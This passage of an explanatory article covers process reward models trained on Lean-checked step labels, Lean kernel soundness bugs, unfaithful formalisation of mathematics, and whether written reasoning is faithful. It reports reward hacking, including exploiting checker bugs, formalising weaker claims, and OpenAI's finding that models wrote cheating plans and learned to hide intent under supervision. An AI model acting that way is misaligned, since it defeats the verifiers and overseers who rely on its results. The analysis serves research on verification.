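| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.75 | 1 | yes | 0.825 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | yes | 0.3 |

Because the two shares are multiplied, a checker that gives every step of this proof the same label gets a step score of zero. In this proof, placing the error one step too early lowers the reward less than placing it one step too late. But on a proof without errors, a checker loses the whole reward for a single false alarm.

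### What the training achieved

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for 500 updates. They trained a second copy in the same way on the human labels of PRM800K, and a third to solve NuminaMath problems, with a reward based on its final answers.

They tested all of these on five benchmarks. LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 proofs held back from the corpus, half of them incorrect, and a checker gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test from outside the corpus. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading its 200 solutions, which leading models wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error. PRMBench also tests whether a checker finds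 the first error, and IMO-GradingBench contains human-graded proofs of olympiad problems. Each benchmark has its own measure, so only the numbers within a column are comparable.

| Model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
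| trained on human labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |

Training on LeanPRM raised accuracy on LeanPRM-Bench from 48.2% to 74.7%, 14.4 points more than training on human labels. This is its largest lead over human labels, but the benchmark is also the one that suits the checker best, because the same pipeline and the same Claude models produced both the benchmark and the training data. The leads of nine to ten points on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence that the checker learned something general. The comparison with the untrained model is less informative on Hard2Verify. The untrained model scored 37.1 there, while guessing would score about 50, probably because many of its answers were in an unreadable format and counted as wrong.

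Claude Sonnet 5, which wrote most of the proofs, is a better checker than the trained model on all four outside benchmarks, but the trained model costs much less to run. Increasing the trained model's size from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters did not help much. Training raised the 8-billion model's score on LeanPRM-Bench from 45.7% to 75.0%, level with the 4-billion model. It raised a 0.6-billion model's score from 22.7% to 54.0%.

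Training the model to solve problems raised its accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but made it slightly worse at every outside checking task. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) reports a similar result on 250 pairs of formal proofs, where general skill at judging answers carried over better than specialised training in the domain.

PRM800K contains solutions to problems with short answers, while LeanPRM contains proofs, so the two training sets differ in more than the source of their labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train a checker on the LeanPRM proofs with labels from a language model, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell how much of the gain comes from Lean's labels and how much from training on proofs.

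### Where human labels did better

On ProcessBench, the checker trained on human labels scored 83.0, against 74.9 for LeanPRM, whose score had barely changed from its starting point. ProcessBench's solutions are short and resemble those in PRM800K. The benchmark also defines an error differently from Hard2Verify. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues told annotators to count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues gave no credit to a step that relied on an insufficiently justified result, which is close to how Lean behaves. A checker that learned from Lean should therefore do well on Hard2Verify and flag too many errors on ProcessBench.

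Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this explains most of the ProcessBench gap, but they have not tested it directly. They counted how often an earlier version of their checker flagged a step earlier than the one the annotators had marked. The number rose from 158 to 236 to 379 as training went on. That fits the explanation, but the training data also changed between the first two counts, and nobody has examined whether the steps flagged early were true but unjustified.

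Human labels on this material are not exact either. Three experts with doctoral-level training labeled each ProcessBench solution with the help of a reference solution, and up to two more were added if the three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues still discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. The remaining labels strongly support checking steps. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% of those to school word problems contained an error, compared with 51.8% of those to the hardest set of olympiad-level problems.

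### Choosing among Olympiad proofs

A checker can also help pick the best of several attempts. IMO-GradingBench has about 33 graded proofs for each of 30 problems. The researchers drew 16 proofs of a problem, let the checker accept or reject each one, and chose at random among those it accepted. The chosen proof was correct 35.9% of the time with the LeanPRM checker, 33.2% with the checker trained on human labels, and 32.4% with a random choice.

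That is a small gain, about one more correct proof for every 29 selections. The checker trained on human labels performed only near chance because it accepted about 79% of the proofs, although people had graded only about 30% as correct. Pandit and colleagues found the same weakness in many other models, which marked nearly every step of a hard proof as correct. LeanPRM's greater strictness is an advantage, but it is far from enough to find the correct proof reliably.

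Nobody has yet used the checker to train a model that writes proofs, though Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest it as a next step. Such training would reward the model for finding sentences that the checker wrongly accepts, so the checker's accuracy on proofs that weren't written to pass it may overstate how well it would work as a reward.

### How exact are the labels?

Two audits tested the labels. In both, Claude Opus 5 judged the mathematics without seeing what LeanPRM had recorded. The first used 99 proofs from the pool before the researchers removed failures of formal code from it. The judge disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

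The second audit looked at the step that LeanPRM had flagged as the first error, with 30 examples from each of six classes:

| Class of first error | Flagged steps that the judge considered sound | Share of incorrect proofs before filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Theorem misapplication | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Other failures of formal code | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
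| Misuse of automatic tactics | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Invalid bound in an inequality | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

The researchers then removed the classes in the first four rows but kept those in the last two, which are the largest mathematical classes. These two account for about half of the remaining incorrect proofs, and the judge considered 26 of their 60 flagged steps sound. With only 60 steps, the true share of sound steps among those flagged in these two classes could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 56%. Even if every label in the four unaudited mathematical classes were right, about a fifth of the remaining incorrect proofs would have a sound step marked as their first error. Because every later step gets the same label, one such mistake can mislabel the rest of a proof.

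Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute most of these cases to correct steps whose Lean line failed for formal reasons, which the second model mistook for mathematical errors. They call Lean an exact mechanical checker, but it is exact only about the Lean line, and labelling the prose takes a further judgement. When Lean accepts a line, the sentence must also mean the same thing, and the audit suggests that it nearly always does. When Lean rejects a line, a language model has to decide why, and it often seems to be wrong. So "correct" labels depend mainly on Lean, while "incorrect" labels also depend on a fallible model. *Safe* has the same asymmetry between its "proved" and "not proved" results.

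The judge may have missed some errors, since it is also a language model and no person checked its answers. Disagreements about what counts as an incorrect step add to the uncertainty. Claude Opus 5 and three other commercial models all mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. One of those proofs stops after its nineteenth step, which only introduces the name S for a sum. LeanPRM labels that step incorrect because the argument ends there without reaching its conclusion. The step contains no false claim, and the models' instructions did not say to label such a step incorrect.

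The checker improved despite all this, which suggests that training can work even with quite noisy labels. The human labels in PRM800K are noisy too.

### Data in which the errors are certain

Simpler logical problems allow more reliable labels for incorrect steps. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a chain of deductions that a prover has verified and then corrupt one step, for example by applying a rule backwards. For most kinds of error, the prover confirms that the corrupted conclusion cannot be derived from what came before. It then recomputes the later steps as if that conclusion were true. Finally, a model translates both chains into prose with the same names and setting, so they differ mainly in their reasoning.

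In this method the position of the first error is known in advance, and nobody has to guess why a check failed. The drawback is that the errors come from fixed templates, while LeanPRM's come from a model's own attempts. Using checkers trained on this data to choose among eight solutions raised average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The best checkers trained on other data reached 57.5% and 61.0%, so the advantage over them is small, especially for Qwen.

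Little of this carried over to mathematics. On ProcessBench, the Llama checker's score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. The trend is encouraging, but Qwen3-4B scored 74.3 on the same measure before LeanPRM training.

### Training on formal symbols, testing on prose

FoVer, the method in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, trains checkers without prose. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write solutions in formal notation, the solver Z3 or the proof assistant Isabelle labels each step, and the same two models learn to predict the labels. The question is whether a checker trained only on symbols becomes better at judging ordinary language.

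Suppose the premises are A, "if A then B" and "if B then C". A solution correctly derives B, then derives C from B but cites "if A then B" as its reason. C follows from the premises as a whole, but not from the ones cited. Z3 runs the same test as PROOF-R1's solver, finds a case in which the cited premises are true and C is false, and labels the step incorrect. Here a failed check comes with a counterexample, which a failed proof search in Lean does not provide.

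FoVer checks each step separately and assumes that the earlier results hold, so a sound step after an error still counts as correct. In Isabelle, it does this by replacing every proof except the one under test with the placeholder `sorry`. The dataset has 40,000 labelled steps, half from logic problems and half from school-level word problems. Half of the steps are labelled "incorrect". Labelling took Z3 under ten minutes for all the logic data and Isabelle about three seconds per step.

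The developers then had each checker choose among seven prose solutions. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after training on the formal data:

| Tasks in ordinary language | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (2 benchmarks) | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Mathematics (4) | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (2) | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
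| Knowledge questions without mathematics (1) | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| Schedules, tracking objects and sorting words (3) | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

Llama's training transferred to two groups of tasks very different from the training data, where it improved by six to eight points. Qwen's scores on those tasks hardly changed, and none of its gains on the last three rows is statistically significant. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, rose only from 86.5% to 87.2% on a selection of five benchmarks.

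Llama's results would also be odd if logical skill had transferred, because its gains were smallest on the logic and mathematics that resemble the training problems. Either half of the data alone produced most of the benefit, and a quarter of the data did about as well as all of it. Perhaps Llama mainly learned the task of labelling steps, which it had never been trained to do, and Qwen needed that training less. FoVer's developers similarly suggest that little has to change when the checker moves to prose, because its output is always the word "correct" or "incorrect", whether the input is formal or not.

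Llama did learn to catch some real errors. In one problem, Sarah was seen at the office from 11 a.m. to 2 p.m., and a solution picked exactly those hours as the time she could have visited an art show. Llama scored that step 0.94 out of 1 before training and 0.06 afterwards.

FoVer's gains were clearer on ProcessBench. The score there measures how reliably the checker rates a correct step above an incorrect one, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Llama's score rose from 67.4 to 77.3 and Qwen's from 75.9 to 85.8. These figures are not comparable with LeanPRM's 74.9 or the low scores in Chi and Wang's experiment, because those require the checker to name the exact step where the first error occurs, which is much harder than rating steps roughly in the right order. On Chi and Wang's data, GPT-5 labelled 86.6% of individual steps correctly but found the first error in only 57.5% of the solutions.

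Formal training made FoVer's checker stricter, as it seems to have done with LeanPRM's. One solution rounded 245/45 to 5.44, which made no difference because the problem asked for a whole number between 4.2 and that value. The model gave the step full marks before the training and 0.68 after it.

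## What does a passed check leave open?

Suppose someone publishes a theorem with one proof in prose and another in Lean, and Lean accepts the second. A reader can still ask whether Lean's kernel made a mistake, whether the Lean statement means the same as the prose statement, and whether the Lean proof follows the prose proof. Kernel mistakes are rare, and the developers fix them quickly. Mismatched statements are more common in Lean code written by AI, and someone usually has to read the code to find them. If the two proofs differ, the theorem is still proved, but Lean has not checked the prose argument. All three questions matter more when a model is rewarded in training for proofs that Lean accepts, because training then favours whatever Lean accepts.

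### Can the kernel be wrong?

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it only because of a bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone could have used the same bug to "prove" any theorem.

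Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the bug in an August 2026 postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean users define new kinds of object by listing the ways to build them. One kind can sit inside another, as when a tree contains a list of smaller trees, and the kernel then builds an auxiliary definition to handle the nesting. If the container had a parameter that its own definition never used, that parameter dropped out of the auxiliary definition and the kernel never checked it, so a malformed expression there could go undetected.

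Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because Lean checks such expressions before it passes a definition to the kernel. The exploit needed a metaprogram, a program that constructs Lean definitions itself, to send a definition straight to the kernel. De Moura describes the bug as an implementation mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. The developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

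Independent checkers are meant to catch such cases. The main one is nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It did not have this bug, but a week-old version accepted the Collatz proof anyway, because an unrelated bug let through the same expression that the official kernel had skipped. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggests that models strong enough to find the kernel bug had only just become available.

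A second checker protects better against accidents than against a deliberate search for a false proof. A proof written in good faith that happens to trigger a bug in one checker is very unlikely to trigger an unrelated bug in the other, but someone searching for a false proof can target bugs in both.

The protection also depends on how independent the programs are. The checker lean4lean derives from the official kernel and so had the Collatz bug too, and Lean's catalogue of checkers lists it as not really independent. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, an article on a website written by an AI model, Lean 4.36.0 comes with four extra kernels: lean4lean, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron. con-leche has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a proof of `False`, and con-ron is a port of con-leche. With the official kernel, that makes five programs but only about three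 separate designs.

Other bugs were found around the same time. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records another bug in several versions of the official kernel, although kernels that construct the relevant rule themselves rejected the bad proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text, which made Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. GPT-5.6 also helped to find this flaw. De Moura said of the Collatz case, "This is going to keep happening," as quoted by the security site Openwall (2026).

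A model in training could exploit a bug in the checker to earn the full reward on any statement, even a false one. GRPO would reinforce the exploit most strongly on the hardest problems, where it might be the only attempt in its group to pass.

The Collatz bug and Hulin's both needed a malicious metaprogram, so a training system can block that kind of exploit by accepting only ordinary tactics. Rechecking with another kernel is also practical, since only accepted proofs need it. People working with models made these discoveries, often while looking for bugs. The discoveries show that current models can help find such exploits, but not how often training would lead a model to one.

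### Does the formal statement say what the prose says?

Lean will compile any well-formed statement, whether or not it is the intended one. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that amounts to this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that xᵏ + yᵏ never equals zᵏ for natural numbers x, y and z when k is at least 3. But the theorem covers only positive whole numbers, and Lean's natural numbers include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the Lean statement is false. This mistake does little damage, because nobody can prove the statement, and the failure to prove it exposes the mistake.

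A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is worse. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. In fact there is no such n, because every number k equals k + 0, so r does not exist either. A translator might nevertheless write:

```
noncomputable def n : ℕ := sInf {k | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ k}
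noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n + 1)
theorem square : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
```

`sInf` picks the smallest member of a set of natural numbers. Functions in Lean have to return something for every input, and for an empty set `sInf` returns 0. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and the proof passes. The Lean theorem is true, but the textbook's definition was empty and the translation hides that. (The example simplifies one from Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*.)

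An expert would notice either problem in a short file, but in advanced mathematics the statement alone can rest on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine the theorem's meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

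Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is a good argument for this theorem because it is meant to list every finite simple group. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the argument doesn't rule out a mistake that makes the list too broad.

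Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code by Buzzard's count. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Buzzard points out that OpenAI released the code alongside the papers without claiming that it always states the main theorem.

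AI reviewers do not yet reliably catch unfaithful translations into Lean. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 checked declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta relied mainly on other AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, went through them and could not find one without a fatal error.

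Mistakes of this kind can spread, because a faulty definition changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are optimistic about AI in mathematics but warn that a badly run effort to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. As a remedy, Liehr and colleagues propose teaching mathematicians to read Lean statements, which takes far less time to learn than writing proofs. Their group practised by asking a language model for two translations of a theorem, one with a deliberate, subtle error, and working out which one was wrong.

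In training, the harm from this gap depends on who writes the formal statement. AlphaProof received its formal statements before it began proving them. A mistranslation could waste training time or teach it about a different problem, but it couldn't make the statement easier to prove. A model that writes both the reasoning and the formal statement can earn the reward by formalising a weaker claim than the one in its prose. PRoSFI limits this because the model formalises only its conclusions. Adding a language model to the reward to judge the translation helps only to the extent that the model being trained can't fool that judge.

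Mismatches also arise without that incentive. Cao and colleagues trained a model whose reward did not depend on the checking program's result, and the model still wrote a program whose formulas did not match the problem about perfect cubes.

### Buzzard's tests for AI-written Lean

Buzzard sets out four questions to ask before trusting Lean code, especially code written by AI. Different kinds of check can answer them:

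| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | A person who can read Lean, including the definitions behind the statement |
| Does the code compile? | Running it, preferably in a sandbox |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Comparing the proved statement with a trusted copy and listing the axioms used |
| Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel? | Rechecking with independent kernels |

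Compiling a formal proof can require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A tool called comparator handles much of the third question. The user puts the theorem in one file and the proposed proof in another, and lists the axioms that the proof may use. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so an extra axiom can let a proof assume the result it is meant to establish. Listing the axioms used in Trail of Bits' fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, reveals an extra one. Comparator can also run nanoda on the proof, according to Lean's package page. This option matters because the Collatz bug got past comparator when it used only the official kernel, as the release notes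 of Lean (2026) for 28 July show.

Buzzard writes that nobody has systematically run these tests on OpenAI's 722 papers, though he has no particular reason to expect failures. Artificial Wasteland applied them to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Two files no longer compiled under the current version of Lean, and after they were repaired, every kernel accepted all 26. But the site had to correct thirteen sentences on its pages that claimed more than the files proved. This is a small self-audit by a model, but in the larger cases too, the wording was more of a problem than the kernel.

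### Does the formal proof follow the written one?

Buzzard's questions do not cover whether the Lean proof makes the same argument as the paper. Bastounis and colleagues think that many people assume it does. They distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In the first, the theorem already has a faithful Lean statement, and the model uses the prose proof as a guide to find any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the model must translate the whole text, preserving the meaning of each definition, lemma and argument. Only success at the second task would confirm the prose proof.

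They show the difference with a small theorem. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The claim is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. Their prose "proof" factors it as

$$p(x)=(x-1)(x+1)^2$$

and says that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and Lean accepted a proof of it, but the prose argument is still wrong.

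A correct argument can also change in translation to Lean. In another test, the prose argument changed coordinates to simplify a symmetric matrix, then added up squares. The Lean proof skipped the change of coordinates and derived its squares directly from the symmetry.

Their main case is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that solutions can "blow up". OpenAI's Lean repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, states two theorems, one for infinite space and one for space that repeats periodically. In both settings, there are smooth starting conditions and smooth forces for which no well-behaved solution lasts for all time. Lean has verified both theorems. The dispute is over whether this also shows that the long paper OpenAI published with the code is correct.

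Bastounis and colleagues compare two of the paper's estimates with the closest Lean theorems. Lemma 8.6 concerns an operation, N⁻¹, that undoes a particular kind of derivative. The paper and the Lean code give different bounds on its result:

$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

‖F‖ with the subscript Cʳ means the largest size of F and its derivatives up to order r. The paper's proof needs m + 4 derivatives of F to control m derivatives of the result. The Lean proof needs m + 5, so its estimate is weaker.

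The difference comes from the method. Both proofs break F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k, and add up the contributions. The paper's terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, while the Lean proof uses a fourth power, which requires an extra derivative. In two dimensions any power above 2 gives a finite sum, so the paper's count of derivatives looks right. The blow-up theorem does not depend on the paper's bound, since the Lean proof needs only the weaker one, but Lean did not check the bound as printed in the paper.

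The other estimate, equation (10.19), helps show that two solutions of a certain problem must be the same by limiting the effect of the difference between their pressures. The paper relies on a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses a more elementary property of the transform and a different inequality. Its bound contains an extra quantity that measures how sharply the difference between the solutions' velocities varies, and the paper's bound cannot be derived from the Lean bound. So Lean did not check the paper's use of the published theorem here.

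When asked about the passage, GPT-6 Astra Ultra identified each of these mismatches in a little over three minutes, so language models can at least help find them. Bastounis and colleagues expect more mismatches, including in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, though they have examined that paper only briefly.

Anders Hansen's team does not claim to have found an error in the prose proof. Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift*, quotes Hansen as saying that the proof may well be right and that the team takes no position on it. The article, from 8 October, includes no response from OpenAI.

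OpenAI's approach can reasonably be defended. In its repository, OpenAI promises formalisations of the "results" in the papers, and the two headline theorems are results. People who formalise mathematics often choose a route that suits the library, and a proof that closely followed the paper would be no more certain. But Lemma 8.6 is also one of the paper's results, and a reader could easily take OpenAI's wording to cover it.

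A passed Lean check verifies the theorem but not each lemma in the paper, as the critics point out. Their abstract also claims that formalization may offer no confidence in the original argument, which seems too strong as a general rule. A formal proof that follows most of a paper's plan is some evidence that the plan works, though it does not show that any particular line is correct.

The distinction matters to mathematicians because they read proofs to learn more than whether a theorem is true. Reed quotes Circelli's complaint that formalisation "is trying to replace peer review". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts that theorems checked in Lean are true but calls this acceptance an appeal to authority. He thinks mathematicians come to understand a claim by trying to refute it, which a certificate does not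 do for them.

### Why no translator can be perfect

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always decide whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. Their argument uses a definition that, like the definition of n above, seems to name a number but may not.

Take a numbered list of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in n and at least nine other variables. For the polynomial numbered e, define nₑ as the smallest n for which the equation

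$$p_e(n,x_1,\dots,x_k)=0$$

has no solution in natural numbers. If there is no such n, the text that uses nₑ is talking about nothing, and a faithful translator has to decline to translate it. A translator that is always right must therefore know, for every e, whether nₑ exists.

Deciding whether nₑ exists is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops and which no algorithm can solve in every case. Earlier work on Hilbert's tenth problem showed that such equations can encode any program, so that the equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. So nₑ exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Even a machine that could answer every halting question could not always determine this. Bastounis and colleagues make the problem as hard as they like by adding more alternating "for every" and "there is" conditions.

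Trying translations until Lean accepts one does not solve this problem, because Lean would accept the unfaithful program with `sInf`. Translating the Lean code back into English, as *HERMES* does, adds a useful check, but the back-translation may also be unfaithful.

The theorem rules out a translator that is always right, but it has little bearing on how often a translator goes wrong on ordinary papers, where the author usually knows that the objects exist. Theorem provers are very useful despite a similar limit, which is that no program can decide every mathematical question. A translator can also leave a case undecided, or require a proof that nₑ exists before using the definition.

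### When any valid proof earns the reward

Bastounis and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop in which a model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. The loop rewards a valid Lean proof without checking that it matches the prose proof. If the prose proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by proving the theorem another way. This is an argument about incentives, which they do not test in a training run.

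For a system like AlphaProof, built only to prove theorems, this freedom is an advantage. It becomes a problem when developers use the reward to improve reasoning in prose, because the reward can go to prose that Lean never checked. The PRoSFI training experiments provide some evidence of this. The whole Lean proofs that compiled usually had little to do with the model's prose, and the reasoning was judged far less sound than when the prover checked each stated step.

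Checking one step at a time leaves less room for the Lean proof to differ from the model's reasoning, because a single step contains little argument of its own. The check then mainly tests whether the step's conclusion follows from the premises it cites. But each step has to be translated into its own formal statement, and any of those translations could be wrong.

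## Does rewarding checked steps make the written reasoning faithful?

Every step in a model's argument can be valid, and every Lean translation exact, even if the argument is not how the model reached its answer. In the earlier problem about Hattie's moral courage, the right answer is "false", because Hattie does gain community respect. A model might choose "false" because it learned in training a tendency to call negated statements false, and only then write two valid deductions that lead to that answer. A prover would accept both deductions. A reader could rely on the conclusion but would be wrong to think the model reached it through those deductions.

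Written reasoning is faithful if it reports the computation that produced the answer. This is separate from whether a Lean translation is faithful to the prose. Reasoning can be faithful or valid without being both. For example, "I guessed from the wording" could accurately report how a model reached its answer, but it would be useless as an argument for that answer. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) cites earlier work in which models justified biased answers without mentioning the feature that had biased them.

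A step reward depends only on the text, so two responses with the same words earn the same reward, whether the model used the steps to reach its answer or wrote them to fit an answer it already had. The reward could still improve faithfulness indirectly. Each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so on a problem too long to solve in one go, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them. On an easy problem, it may have settled on an answer before it writes the first step. Step rewards should therefore help faithfulness more on hard problems, but this is only a prediction. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* states that PRoSFI's format "enforces faithful, step-by-step reasoning", but its experiments measured judged soundness, which concerns only the written argument.

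### Training explanations to carry a verdict

Ananthula and Kumarappan tried to tie explanations to a checker's verdict from inside the model. Each of their training examples contains a problem, an explanation in prose and a short claim that a program can check, such as whether Lean accepts a given proof. As a model processes the explanation, it computes hidden states, which are lists of numbers representing each word in its context. The researchers average these over the explanation and train a simple classifier to predict the checker's verdict from the average. They add the classifier's error to the usual training loss:

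$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_{\text{claim}} L_{\text{claim}} + \lambda_{\text{verdict}} L_{\text{verdict}}$$

The first term trains the model to predict the next word, the second to make the right claim, and the third to let the classifier recover the verdict from the hidden states. The experiments use no reinforcement learning, and the models are small, mostly GPT-2 with 124 million parameters or networks of two to four layers.

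The Lean experiment used 1,000 short proofs built from six templates, with Lean's verdict on each. With the extra loss, the classifier recovered the verdict from the explanation in all 200 test examples, compared with about half without it, which is no better than chance. The hidden states contained the verdict, but the model did not reliably use it, and its own claim about whether Lean accepted the proof was right only 64% of the time.

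The researchers also paired correct proofs with explanations of supposed errors, and faulty proofs with favourable explanations. The classifier's verdict matched the explanation every time. It had learned to recognise whether an explanation was favourable, which was fairly easy because the explanations used a small stock of phrases.

A separate experiment on artificial data comes closest to testing faithfulness. The researchers paired examples that had different answers. They ran the model on one example but replaced its hidden states over the explanation with those from the other. If the model then gives the other example's answer, its answer depends on the explanation. This happened in 73% to 89% of 64 pairs for models trained with the extra loss, and in 31% for a model trained without it, even though that model also answered correctly. So training can make an answer depend more on the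 explanation, at least in a two-layer network where the problem itself has eight possible hidden states.

The method did much worse at producing accurate prose. In an experiment on computer code, the model read a short program, wrote an explanation and made 12 structured claims about matters such as running time. The classifier recovered the correct claims from the explanation's hidden states 98.6% of the time, compared with 28.6% without the extra loss. One program was selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item in a list. The structured claims correctly gave a running time that grows with the square of the list's length, but the prose read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave a running time that grows in proportion to the length. Across the examples reviewed, the prose gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, less than the 33% expected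 from guessing among three options.

The training data deliberately paired programs with explanations of other programs, so the model was imitating wrong explanations. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how often models write misleading explanations in ordinary use, but it does show that a verdict can be almost perfectly decodable while the words are wrong. Ananthula and Kumarappan call the prose unfaithful because it and the claims describe different programs. They do not say they traced the computation behind the claims. Raising the weight of the verdict term from 1 to 10,000 did not improve the prose, and a pretrained GPT-2 did no better than one trained from scratch. When the classifier was given only the model's probabilities for possible words, its accuracy fell from 100% to about 70%, so much of the information was evidently in the hidden states and not in the text.

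A step reward, by contrast, scores the words themselves. Ananthula and Kumarappan recommend this kind of training as the way to close the gap. A checker could compare the running time stated in the prose with the correct one and withhold the reward if they differ. That would make the explanation true of the program, but the model may still have found its answer another way. They therefore propose combining such rewards with tests such as replacing hidden states. PRoSFI's experiments did not include this kind of test.

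### A penalty on private reasoning

Many current models write long private reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that its models often wrote out plans to cheat on a task, using phrases such as "Let's hack". It also warned that strong supervision of this reasoning can teach models to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave.

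Google has since described an accidental example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In a small training run that did not contribute to any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The table shows how signs of these shortcuts, or reward hacks, changed. Its figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

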